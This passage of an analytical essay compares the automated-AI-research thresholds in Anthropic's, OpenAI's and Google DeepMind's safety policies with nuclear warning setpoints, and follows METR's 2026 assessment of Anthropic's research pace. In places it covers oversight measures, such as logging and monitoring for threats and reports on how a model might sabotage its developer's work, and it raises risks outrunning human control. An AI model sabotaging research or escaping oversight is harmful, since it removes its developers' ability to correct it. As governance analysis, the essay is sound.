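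6. **Does the action still work once the level has been reached?** Someone should have tested it under those conditions, not only in normal ones.
7. **Who can change the level or switch it off?** They should need permission from somebody outside the organisation, or at least have to publish the change before it takes effect.
8. **What ends it?** Without a written condition, an alert can drag on until people stop noticing it, or end as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

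## The levels AI developers have set for automated research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that lists levels of dangerous capability, called *thresholds*, and the protections the company plans to have when a model reaches them. All three policies include at least one threshold for automated AI research. None of the companies has calculated a danger point as reactor engineers do, so it is often unclear whether a threshold marks the danger point or a warning level below it.

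### Anthropic: replacing its researchers or doubling the pace

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its threshold covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. The examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests only for AI research, because that is easier to assess and could speed up all the others. It considers the threshold met if either of these is true:

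1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
2. AI capabilities overall are improving at twice the baseline pace, or Anthropic expects them to, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling.

The first condition is a leading indicator because it depends on what the models could do, so it can be met while Anthropic still employs everyone. The second is mostly a lagging indicator, although the word "expect" lets the company act on a forecast.

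Anthropic explains a doubled pace with an example. In a normal year, developers might triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms. *Effective compute*, which combines the two, would then grow ninefold. At twice the pace, it would grow ninefold twice in one year, or 81-fold. Doubling every researcher's output might increase the pace by much less, because research also needs other things, such as chips for experiments.

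Progress must be twice as fast as each of two baselines: the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The April 2026 version used only the first baseline, and the July version added the second. Suppose a shortage of chips would have halved the pace, but AI made up the loss. Progress would be twice as fast as without AI, which could have met the April test, but it would not meet the July test because it would be no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic added the second baseline because it wants the threshold to catch the start of a loop that keeps accelerating, and in this example the pace could stay flat for as long as the two effects cancelled out.

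That is reasonable if acceleration is the only concern. But a company in this position would already depend heavily on AI researchers, and if the shortage eased, its pace could double without the AI becoming any more capable. The July version also requires that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, while the April wording, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) quote in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, required only that it could. Both changes made the threshold harder to meet, and Anthropic declared it met four months later.

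Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, test Claude's behaviour systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed.

Anthropic separately lists what the whole industry ought to do. For example, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that neither a powerful state nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone, because it thinks that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. It does promise to delay development in two cases. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until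 it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until its protections match theirs.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to approve a risk report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. The two officers also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic only has to publish a change by the day it takes effect, whereas the owner of a nuclear plant needs the regulator's approval to replace its emergency scheme.

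### OpenAI: a better assistant, then a fivefold pace

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

A model reaches *High* when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have stronger security. A model reaches *Critical* when it can fully automate AI research and so improve itself repeatedly. Either of two indicators is enough. OpenAI's leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. Its lagging indicator is a full generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. At *Critical*, OpenAI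 must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI comes closer than Anthropic to describing a danger point. It expects that at Critical, new risks, including risks to human control of the AI, could emerge faster than its current oversight could find and reduce them. High works as the warning level, by which OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical. But nobody can say how large the margin between High and Critical is, because OpenAI defines High by comparing a model to an assistant, while the lagging sign of Critical is based on a comparison of lengths of time.

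OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has the same instruction to halt as the one for self-improvement, and its use gives some idea of what "halt" means in practice. On 7 August 2026, soon after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold, and much of the work on Astra stopped until it met new security rules. Some Astra training continued under those rules, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the decision. If OpenAI treats self-improvement the same way, reaching Critical would lead to a partial pause while engineers build safeguards, rather than a long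 stop.

### Google DeepMind: an alert below the threshold

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the first when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Anterola and colleagues point out that the framework doesn't specify what "substantially" means. A model reaches the second when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

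DeepMind also sets *alert thresholds* below these. An alert threshold is a test result indicating that a model might reach the main threshold before the next round of tests. If capabilities start to grow faster, DeepMind can test more often or lower the alert threshold. The alert threshold resembles a reactor's setpoint more than anything in the other two policies does, because its margin has a stated purpose, to cover progress between tests. The size of the margin still depends on a forecast of that progress.

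| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger point | Not stated; the concern is self-improvement that keeps accelerating | Critical, when risks outrun oversight | The two main thresholds |
| Warning level | Replacement of its researchers, or a 2× pace | High, an assistant for every researcher | Alert threshold |
| Margin | Not stated | No common unit | Enough to cover the time between tests |
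| What is measured | What models can do; pace of progress | Help to researchers; then research ability or pace | Test results; pace of progress |
| Action | Security research, logging, outside review | Stronger security at High, a halt at Critical | Closer assessment at the alert, stronger security at the threshold |

### The margin that Anthropic dropped

In its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic originally set a sixfold safety margin: its tests were meant to give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Anthropic also planned to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model just below the warning level could grow fourfold before its next test, leaving a margin of only a factor of 1.5. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's later example, the full margin would last about ten months. If effective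 compute grew ninefold every six months, it would last about five.

Setting such a buffer requires predicting what a model with six times the effective compute could do. In an October 2024 review that is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that it could not do this confidently. It had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were rising fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

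Anthropic's new policy dropped the number and asked for informal estimates and an argument that each model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. This left outsiders with no way to tell when a model had used up the margin. There was a good case for dropping the number, since nobody could show whether six was too much or too little, but reactor engineers who have too little data must assume a larger error, which widens the margin.

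The definition of the threshold has also changed repeatedly:

| Date | Anthropic's threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | First threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: full automation of entry-level research work, and dramatic acceleration |
| February 2026 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, with a clarification that it means overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
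| July 2026 | The pace must also be double the fastest earlier period |

The entry-level threshold of 2025 could serve as an early warning level. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached it, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. The company had already promised not to rely on that judgement alone. For every model clearly more capable than the earlier Opus 4.5, it would publish a report on how the model might sabotage the company's work and what would prevent this. Publishing a report takes little effort, so the company can do it when a model may or may not have reached the threshold, without arguing over exactly when the model crossed it.

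Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.4 has no threshold for entry-level research work, but it has one for AI systems with enough access and autonomy to make serious sabotage plausible, and that threshold requires much the same analysis. Anthropic also says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding protections.

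### Danger at three times the pace, warning at two

In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, Tom Davidson (2025) of the research organisation Forethought proposes both a danger point and a warning level. The danger point is AI that makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Davidson expects that this would require AI to automate more than three-quarters of research tasks, and that progress might soon become faster still. The warning level is twice the 2020–23 pace. He says a company that reaches it should pause development unless it already has strong protections, including security that can stop a state from stealing its models and an outside body that approves high-stakes decisions.

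Software progress means better algorithms, data and tools, and leaves out growth in computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI measure overall progress, so their numbers are not directly comparable with Davidson's. Anthropic's example gives a way to convert them. Computing power and algorithms contribute equally there, so if only the software half speeds up:

overall pace = (1 + software pace) ÷ 2

| Level | Software pace | Overall pace |
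|---|---|---|
| Davidson's warning level | 2× | 1.5× |
| Davidson's danger point | 3× | 2× |
| Anthropic's doubled pace | 3× | 2× |
| OpenAI's lagging sign for Critical | 9× | 5× |

By this conversion, Anthropic's threshold is at Davidson's danger point, and OpenAI's lagging sign is far beyond it. The result depends on how much software contributes. In Davidson's example, better software halves the computing power needed for training each year, a slower gain than the threefold yearly improvement in Anthropic's example. If computing power still tripled yearly, software progress would have to become about 3.6 times as fast to double the overall pace, so Anthropic's threshold would be past Davidson's danger point.

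Davidson calls his proposal a rough research note, but his instructions for measuring the warning level are more precise than those in the companies' policies. The level is reached when a company makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is a plausible cause. If better software had been halving the computing power needed for training every year, an eightfold reduction in 18 months would meet the threshold. The long period guards against a lucky streak. If AI is very likely to be the cause, luck is less of a concern, and a year's progress in six months is enough.

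To find the cause, companies would survey their staff and run randomised trials of how much AI helps them. If the pace doubled and the cause was unclear, Davidson would want the company to pause, at least temporarily, while it investigated.

An 18-month measure is slow to react to a sudden jump. If software progress went overnight from its normal pace to 3×, the company would spend nine months at the danger point before the warning came, because only then would nine months at the normal pace and nine at 3× add up to three years of progress.

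Davidson therefore adds a test of what AI can do. A company might choose ten research tasks and reason that an AI that cannot do five of them unaided could not triple the pace. The tasks should be easy enough that failing them rules out the danger, and the company would write harder ones as its models came close to passing.

An easy test will produce many false alarms, and a pause is a disruptive response to a false alarm. Under Davidson's proposal, a company that doubted the result could give a few employees the new model and measure how much faster they worked. If it then resumed development, it would review the decision every month for six months and set a new test that would make it pause. It would be less disruptive to run the trial first and pause only if the results were worrying, much as health workers investigate at the lower meningitis threshold and vaccinate at the higher one.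 But this would work only if the trial took less time than the jump from 2× to 3×.

### A break in the trend

Most of Davidson's evidence would come from inside the company. Anterola and colleagues wanted a threshold that outsiders could check, and in July 2026 proposed one based on public test scores. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into one score. The procedure has three steps:

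1. Score the company's models over time.
2. Fit a baseline trend to a fixed period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. A baseline that moved forward each year would absorb the acceleration and might never show a break.
3. Divide the company's latest rate of improvement by the baseline rate. The threshold is a ratio of at least 5, measured over at least three months. If a company releases models more often than that, compare the latest one with an earlier predecessor.

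They tried it on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. For the baseline they simply used the improvement between two models of 2024 and 2025:

| Comparison | Scores | Days | Points per year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
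| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos | 152 to 161 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |

Mythos gained as many points over Opus 4.5 in 134 days as Anthropic's models had previously gained in 357, a ratio of 2.7. To reach a ratio of 5, it would have needed a score of about 175. The calculation is rough because Anterola and colleagues took the scores from Anthropic's own report, which used a different selection of tests from Epoch's, and because the baseline comes from only two models. Even so, 2.7 is well above 2 and well below 5, so the result would count as a warning if the threshold were 2 but not if it were 5. The ratio alone would not have met Anthropic's threshold, which also requires a plausible link to automation.

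Anterola and colleagues chose 5× because they wanted a minimum that all three companies had in effect accepted, and OpenAI's lagging sign was the least demanding. They calculate that 5× can match Anthropic's threshold in total extra progress. Three months at 5× produce 15 months' worth of progress and a year at 2× produces 24, both 12 more than normal. But each further month of delay brings five months' worth of progress at 5×, compared with two at 2×. A level that every company can accept is useful for an audit or a law, but is probably too high for an early warning.

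The measure also lags, because a new model cannot have helped to create itself. Its score reflects the help that earlier models gave, and the next step may be faster. Companies could also delay a release to make the rate look lower. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside audits could detect this.

The procedure does not require proof that AI caused the acceleration. The stated rationale is that faster progress, whatever its cause, leaves less time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological weapons. That is a good reason for closer scrutiny, but a weaker one for halting automated research in particular if the acceleration came from a large purchase of chips.

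### A limit on the length of tasks

A 2026 essay, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, proposes a trigger based on what AI can do instead of how fast it is improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The essay calls for a halt when the horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts.

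The essay mainly objects that both signs in OpenAI's Critical threshold come too late. The first, an AI that outperforms human research scientists, could already speed up research enormously. If "several months" in the lagging sign means six, OpenAI would have made at least two and a half years' worth of progress in that time before it had to stop.

OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. It must first acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and decide, by its own judgement, that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. According to the essay, outside organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement.

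The essay also argues that nobody can measure a fivefold acceleration reliably. OpenAI does not define a generation of improvement, and estimates of past progress are uncertain. Epoch estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for training every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95 per cent range), a threefold spread. The criticism of OpenAI's wording is fair, but the uncertainty is a bigger problem for lower thresholds, because a threefold spread could easily hide a doubling, while a fivefold change would be easier to see.

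A time horizon is easier to define, but METR's tests may not include long enough tasks. Anterola and colleagues rejected the measure for their own proposal because, by May 2026, the tests contained only a few tasks that the best models could not complete. Someone would have to write much longer tasks and time people on them. Having people attempt 50 two-month tasks once each would take more than eight years of skilled work. The essay acknowledges that two months is somewhat arbitrary, and treats it as more important to commit to a definite number in advance and have an independent body judge when a model has reached it.

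### Why the wording stays flexible

Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be adequate. It dropped its fixed tests in 2024 because, it said, they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It has also found lists of required controls too rigid, and now prefers to require a strong argument that a system is safe. It admits that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

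OpenAI has moved in a similar direction, writing in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the evidence-based safety arguments used in aviation and nuclear power as an aspiration. It argues that the same rigour is hard to achieve for AI because AI develops new and complex behaviour at each level of capability.

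These are good reasons to keep the tests flexible, but weaker reasons to keep the threshold flexible. North Anna's engineers could revise their estimates of instrument error while the analytical limit stayed at 118 per cent. A developer could likewise replace a test that had become too easy and leave the threshold at twice the pace of a fixed period. Anthropic's 2026 revisions went further and changed what had to double. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the chip-shortage example supports this. But when the company that has to act on a threshold also decides what it means, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision clarifies the threshold or weakens it.

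A common measure would help with this. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) reported early signs that AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI has since urged Congress to adopt shared measures of progress towards self-improvement. It also proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, as ai-today.org reported in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the first check should cover how well people can monitor a model, but did not say where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

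## The first threshold declared met: Anthropic in 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The declaration appeared in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a revised prospectus for its first public sale of shares. A day earlier, the company had concluded that its newest model did not meet the threshold. It had become steadily less sure of the answer since February:

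| Date in 2026 | Conclusion or action |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 has not reached the older, entry-level threshold, but this is getting harder to rule out |
| August | Anthropic: AI makes research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| 2 November | Anthropic: it may "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR: the models of mid-July may already have crossed it |
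| 9 November | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic: the threshold is met |
| 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new advanced models is on hold |

### From a staff survey to leading indicators

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think it supported the conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that Opus 4.6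 could not do research unaided in key fields. METR asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models the company had on 15 July, a week after the latest version of the threshold took effect. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its best released model, Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly.

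The size of Model 2's advance over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher, about a month's progress, on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. But on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 only 50.3. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic gave Model 2 less training in general skills because it was for internal use. If so, a jump in the ability that matters most for automated research might not show up in a general index. The substitution test also produced an odd result, since Mythos 5 scored lower than the earlier Mythos Preview, which scored 54.8 per cent.

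The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed on how close the company was to the threshold. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible.

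METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because none of Anthropic's measurements could distinguish 1.97 from 2.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not. The two organisations therefore disagreed more about how to describe a borderline case than about the numbers.

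### Measuring a doubling

METR published a second study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at the company. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

The main public measurement compares how fast AECI scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

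| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Anthropic's models, with other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to standard tests than other companies' models. The scores also cover only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum on many of the tests. METR raised a similar problem on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

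Anthropic's estimates had been rising through the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces them from at least 1.5× in the September documentation for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7× in the documentation for a later Haiku model. Adding recent internal models brings the figure to METR's 1.9×. He notes that someone who saw only the released models could reasonably conclude that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in pace.

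Anthropic's threshold also requires automation to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, but AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It calls this judgement very uncertain.

These two figures suggest that Anthropic had not yet observed a doubling by the strictest reading of its policy. One of the policy's two baselines is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, that pace would be about 1.2 times the company's earlier pace. The actual pace, 1.9 times the earlier one, would then be only about 1.6 times the baseline.

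In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reads the policy differently. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity. She compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and asks only whether AI is a plausible cause of the difference. On that reading, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Because METR's estimates are so close to two, whether the threshold has been met can depend on the choice of baseline.

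#### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra also estimates how much AI must help each researcher for overall progress to double. Since the doubling did not come from faster growth in computing power for training, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast as before.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

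research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI. She compares this to giving each of them ten days of working time for every day that passes.

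Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12 in informal reports. This is weak support, because METR warned in its review of the February survey that people struggle to judge such things accurately. The tenfold figure also depends heavily on the square root. If experiments were less of a constraint than Cotra assumes, a smaller increase in labour would be enough.

METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although some researchers saw early signs of such contributions. This suggests that laboratories still need people even when AI greatly speeds up their work.

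### A threshold that no single model had met

Anthropic's two conclusions of 9 and 10 November answered different questions. In the documentation for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic assessed that model against the threshold, and judged that it was not close to being able to replace the company's researchers and had probably not doubled the pace of progress. In the prospectus, Anthropic considered the company's progress as a whole.

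The pace of progress can only be measured across a series of models, including some, like Model 2, that Anthropic never releases. Its staff can use these models in their research, and can use others for months before their release. METR therefore dated each model from the day most employees could use it.

The policy also lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. Suppose the pace is 1.9× today and the company forecasts 2.2× once its next model is helping with research. Anthropic can declare the threshold met now, instead of waiting until it has finished the model, put it to work and seen the results in the scores of later models. According to Zinner, who quotes the filing, the determination rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

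Anthropic had good reason to distrust observed progress. In the original prospectus of 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the first amendment, on 2 November, it added that this had happened before. In the second amendment, it described much of its evidence as lagging.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic did not let METR publish them.

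### Who could see the evidence

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from both reports. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, because details of how AI improves research at one laboratory could help a rival do the same.

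It does not explain why only one outside group should see the evidence. A government agency or a second evaluator could examine it in confidence, much as the NRC reviews reactor designs that contain trade secrets. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with allowing the investigation, but endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

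The public learned of the determination through the share sale. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days later. Anthropic and existing shareholders were offering 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of a prospectus, so the sale gave Anthropic a strong reason to keep its disclosures up to date.

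Anthropic had less to lose by declaring this threshold met than a volcano observatory has by evacuating a town, because faster research, though a risk, is also what investors hope to buy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed. A threshold that required the company to stop work would be a harder test of its willingness to declare a threshold met.

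### Was the warning early?

The determination came almost four months after 15 July, when METR thinks Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold. At twice the baseline pace, those four months would bring almost eight months' worth of baseline progress. The determination came about 13 months after the start of the acceleration that METR measured.

A reactor engineer would have set the alarm lower to allow for measurement error. The top of METR's 95 per cent interval, 2.8, is almost 1.5 times its central estimate of 1.9. If the error is always in that proportion, an estimate of about 1.4 has an interval that reaches 2. Anthropic's estimate for Opus 5.5 was at least 1.5 in September, and the private August report contained an indicator close to 2. An alarm set at 1.4 would therefore have gone off at least several weeks sooner, and probably by August.

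A warning level of 1.4 would also have produced more false alarms. But most of what Anthropic plans to do at the threshold, such as security research and better records, would be useful even if the pace had not quite doubled. The company could have started this work at 1.4 and kept more disruptive measures for a higher level.

Whether the warning was early enough depends on how far away the danger point is, which nobody knows. METR's finding that the July models posed a low risk suggests that some margin remained. But a doubled overall pace corresponds to roughly a tripled software pace, which is Davidson's danger point. Cotra calculates that if acceleration keeps producing more acceleration, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. The extrapolation rests on a short, noisy trend, but it is enough to make a four-month delay matter.

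### What Anthropic did about it

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Its policy calls for the security research, logging, testing and reviewed risk reports described earlier. Under the policy, Anthropic also aims for its own testers to find more ways around its models' safeguards than all participants in its public reward programmes combined.

Some of this work had begun by April, when Anthropic reported that it had launched the ambitious research projects in its safety roadmap and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. On 10 November, it told investors that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and would publish further reports. Nuclear plant staff, by contrast, know what each emergency class requires before they declare it.

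Twenty days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's policy allows such a pause but does not require one at this threshold. That month Amodei also proposed that the law require a wait before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

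The pause is evidence against the view that Anthropic would take no costly step alone. In October, Mowshowitz had understood the company to be saying that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Withholding new models could cost it sales while it had $895.4 billion of commitments for computing power, a figure from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

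But pausing releases is poorly suited to the hazard this threshold covers. Although it keeps a powerful new model away from criminals and gives defenders more time, it does not by itself stop Anthropic's researchers from using that model to build the next one. Outsiders may also learn less about what the company's best models can do. OpenAI's partial pause in August applied to training, so it acted more directly on the pace of development.

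Mowshowitz had predicted in his review of the August report that AI companies would treat their thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, he expected the company to change the threshold or find another way around it. If a model was plainly dangerous but had not technically crossed a threshold, he expected the company to act anyway. Anthropic's decisions fit the second half of his prediction fairly well, since it declared the threshold met before it thought any current model had met it, and then took a step the threshold did not require.

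He would rather companies honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count. Other developers, governments and Anthropic's own staff cannot tell from good judgement in November what will happen at the next threshold, and they need to know that in advance to prepare for it.

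## Where the precedents fail for AI research, and where they hold

A made-up example shows how a hazard that speeds itself up can grow too fast for a careful warning rule. Suppose AI progress starts at its normal pace, 1×, and the pace x grows according to dx/dt = 0.5x², with time in years. The 0.5 has no evidence behind it and only keeps the arithmetic simple. The pace reaches 2× after 12 months and 3× after 16. At month 24 the equation gives an infinite pace, so something would have to slow it down before then.

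Take 3× as the danger point, which is Davidson's figure for software progress, and watch for it with his two rules for detecting a doubled pace. The slower rule requires three baseline years of progress within 18 months, and the quicker one requires one baseline year within six months. The last column shows what happens if the pace grows at a constant rate instead (dx/dt = 0.5x):

| Event | Growth that speeds itself up | Growth at a constant rate |
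|---|---|---|
| Pace reaches 2× | Month 12 | Month 17 |
| Six-month rule fires | Month 15, at 2.6× | Month 20, at 2.3× |
| Pace reaches 3× | Month 16 | Month 26 |
| 18-month rule fires | Month 19, at 4.6× | Month 25, at 2.8× |

Both rules average the pace over a period, so the slow early months pull the average below the current pace. At a constant growth rate this matters little, and the 18-month rule fires about a month before the danger point. When growth speeds itself up, the same rule fires almost three months too late. The six-month rule fires in time but leaves only about five weeks to respond.

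Early on, nobody could tell which of the two cases they were in, because after six months the pace would be 1.33× in one and 1.28× in the other. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace had a much wider range than that, from 1.5× to 2.8×.

### Is AI research accelerating like this?

The most striking evidence of acceleration comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it writes code. The model under test proposes each experiment and interprets the result, while a second model, the same in every trial, does the programming. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single chip. *TasteVal* uses eight research tasks, such as selecting training data. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task is the standard.

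Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15–4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing to reach the same scores, and it did so at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. A warning level based on efficiency could therefore have been reached in 2026, while one based on a change in the growth of final scores would not have been.

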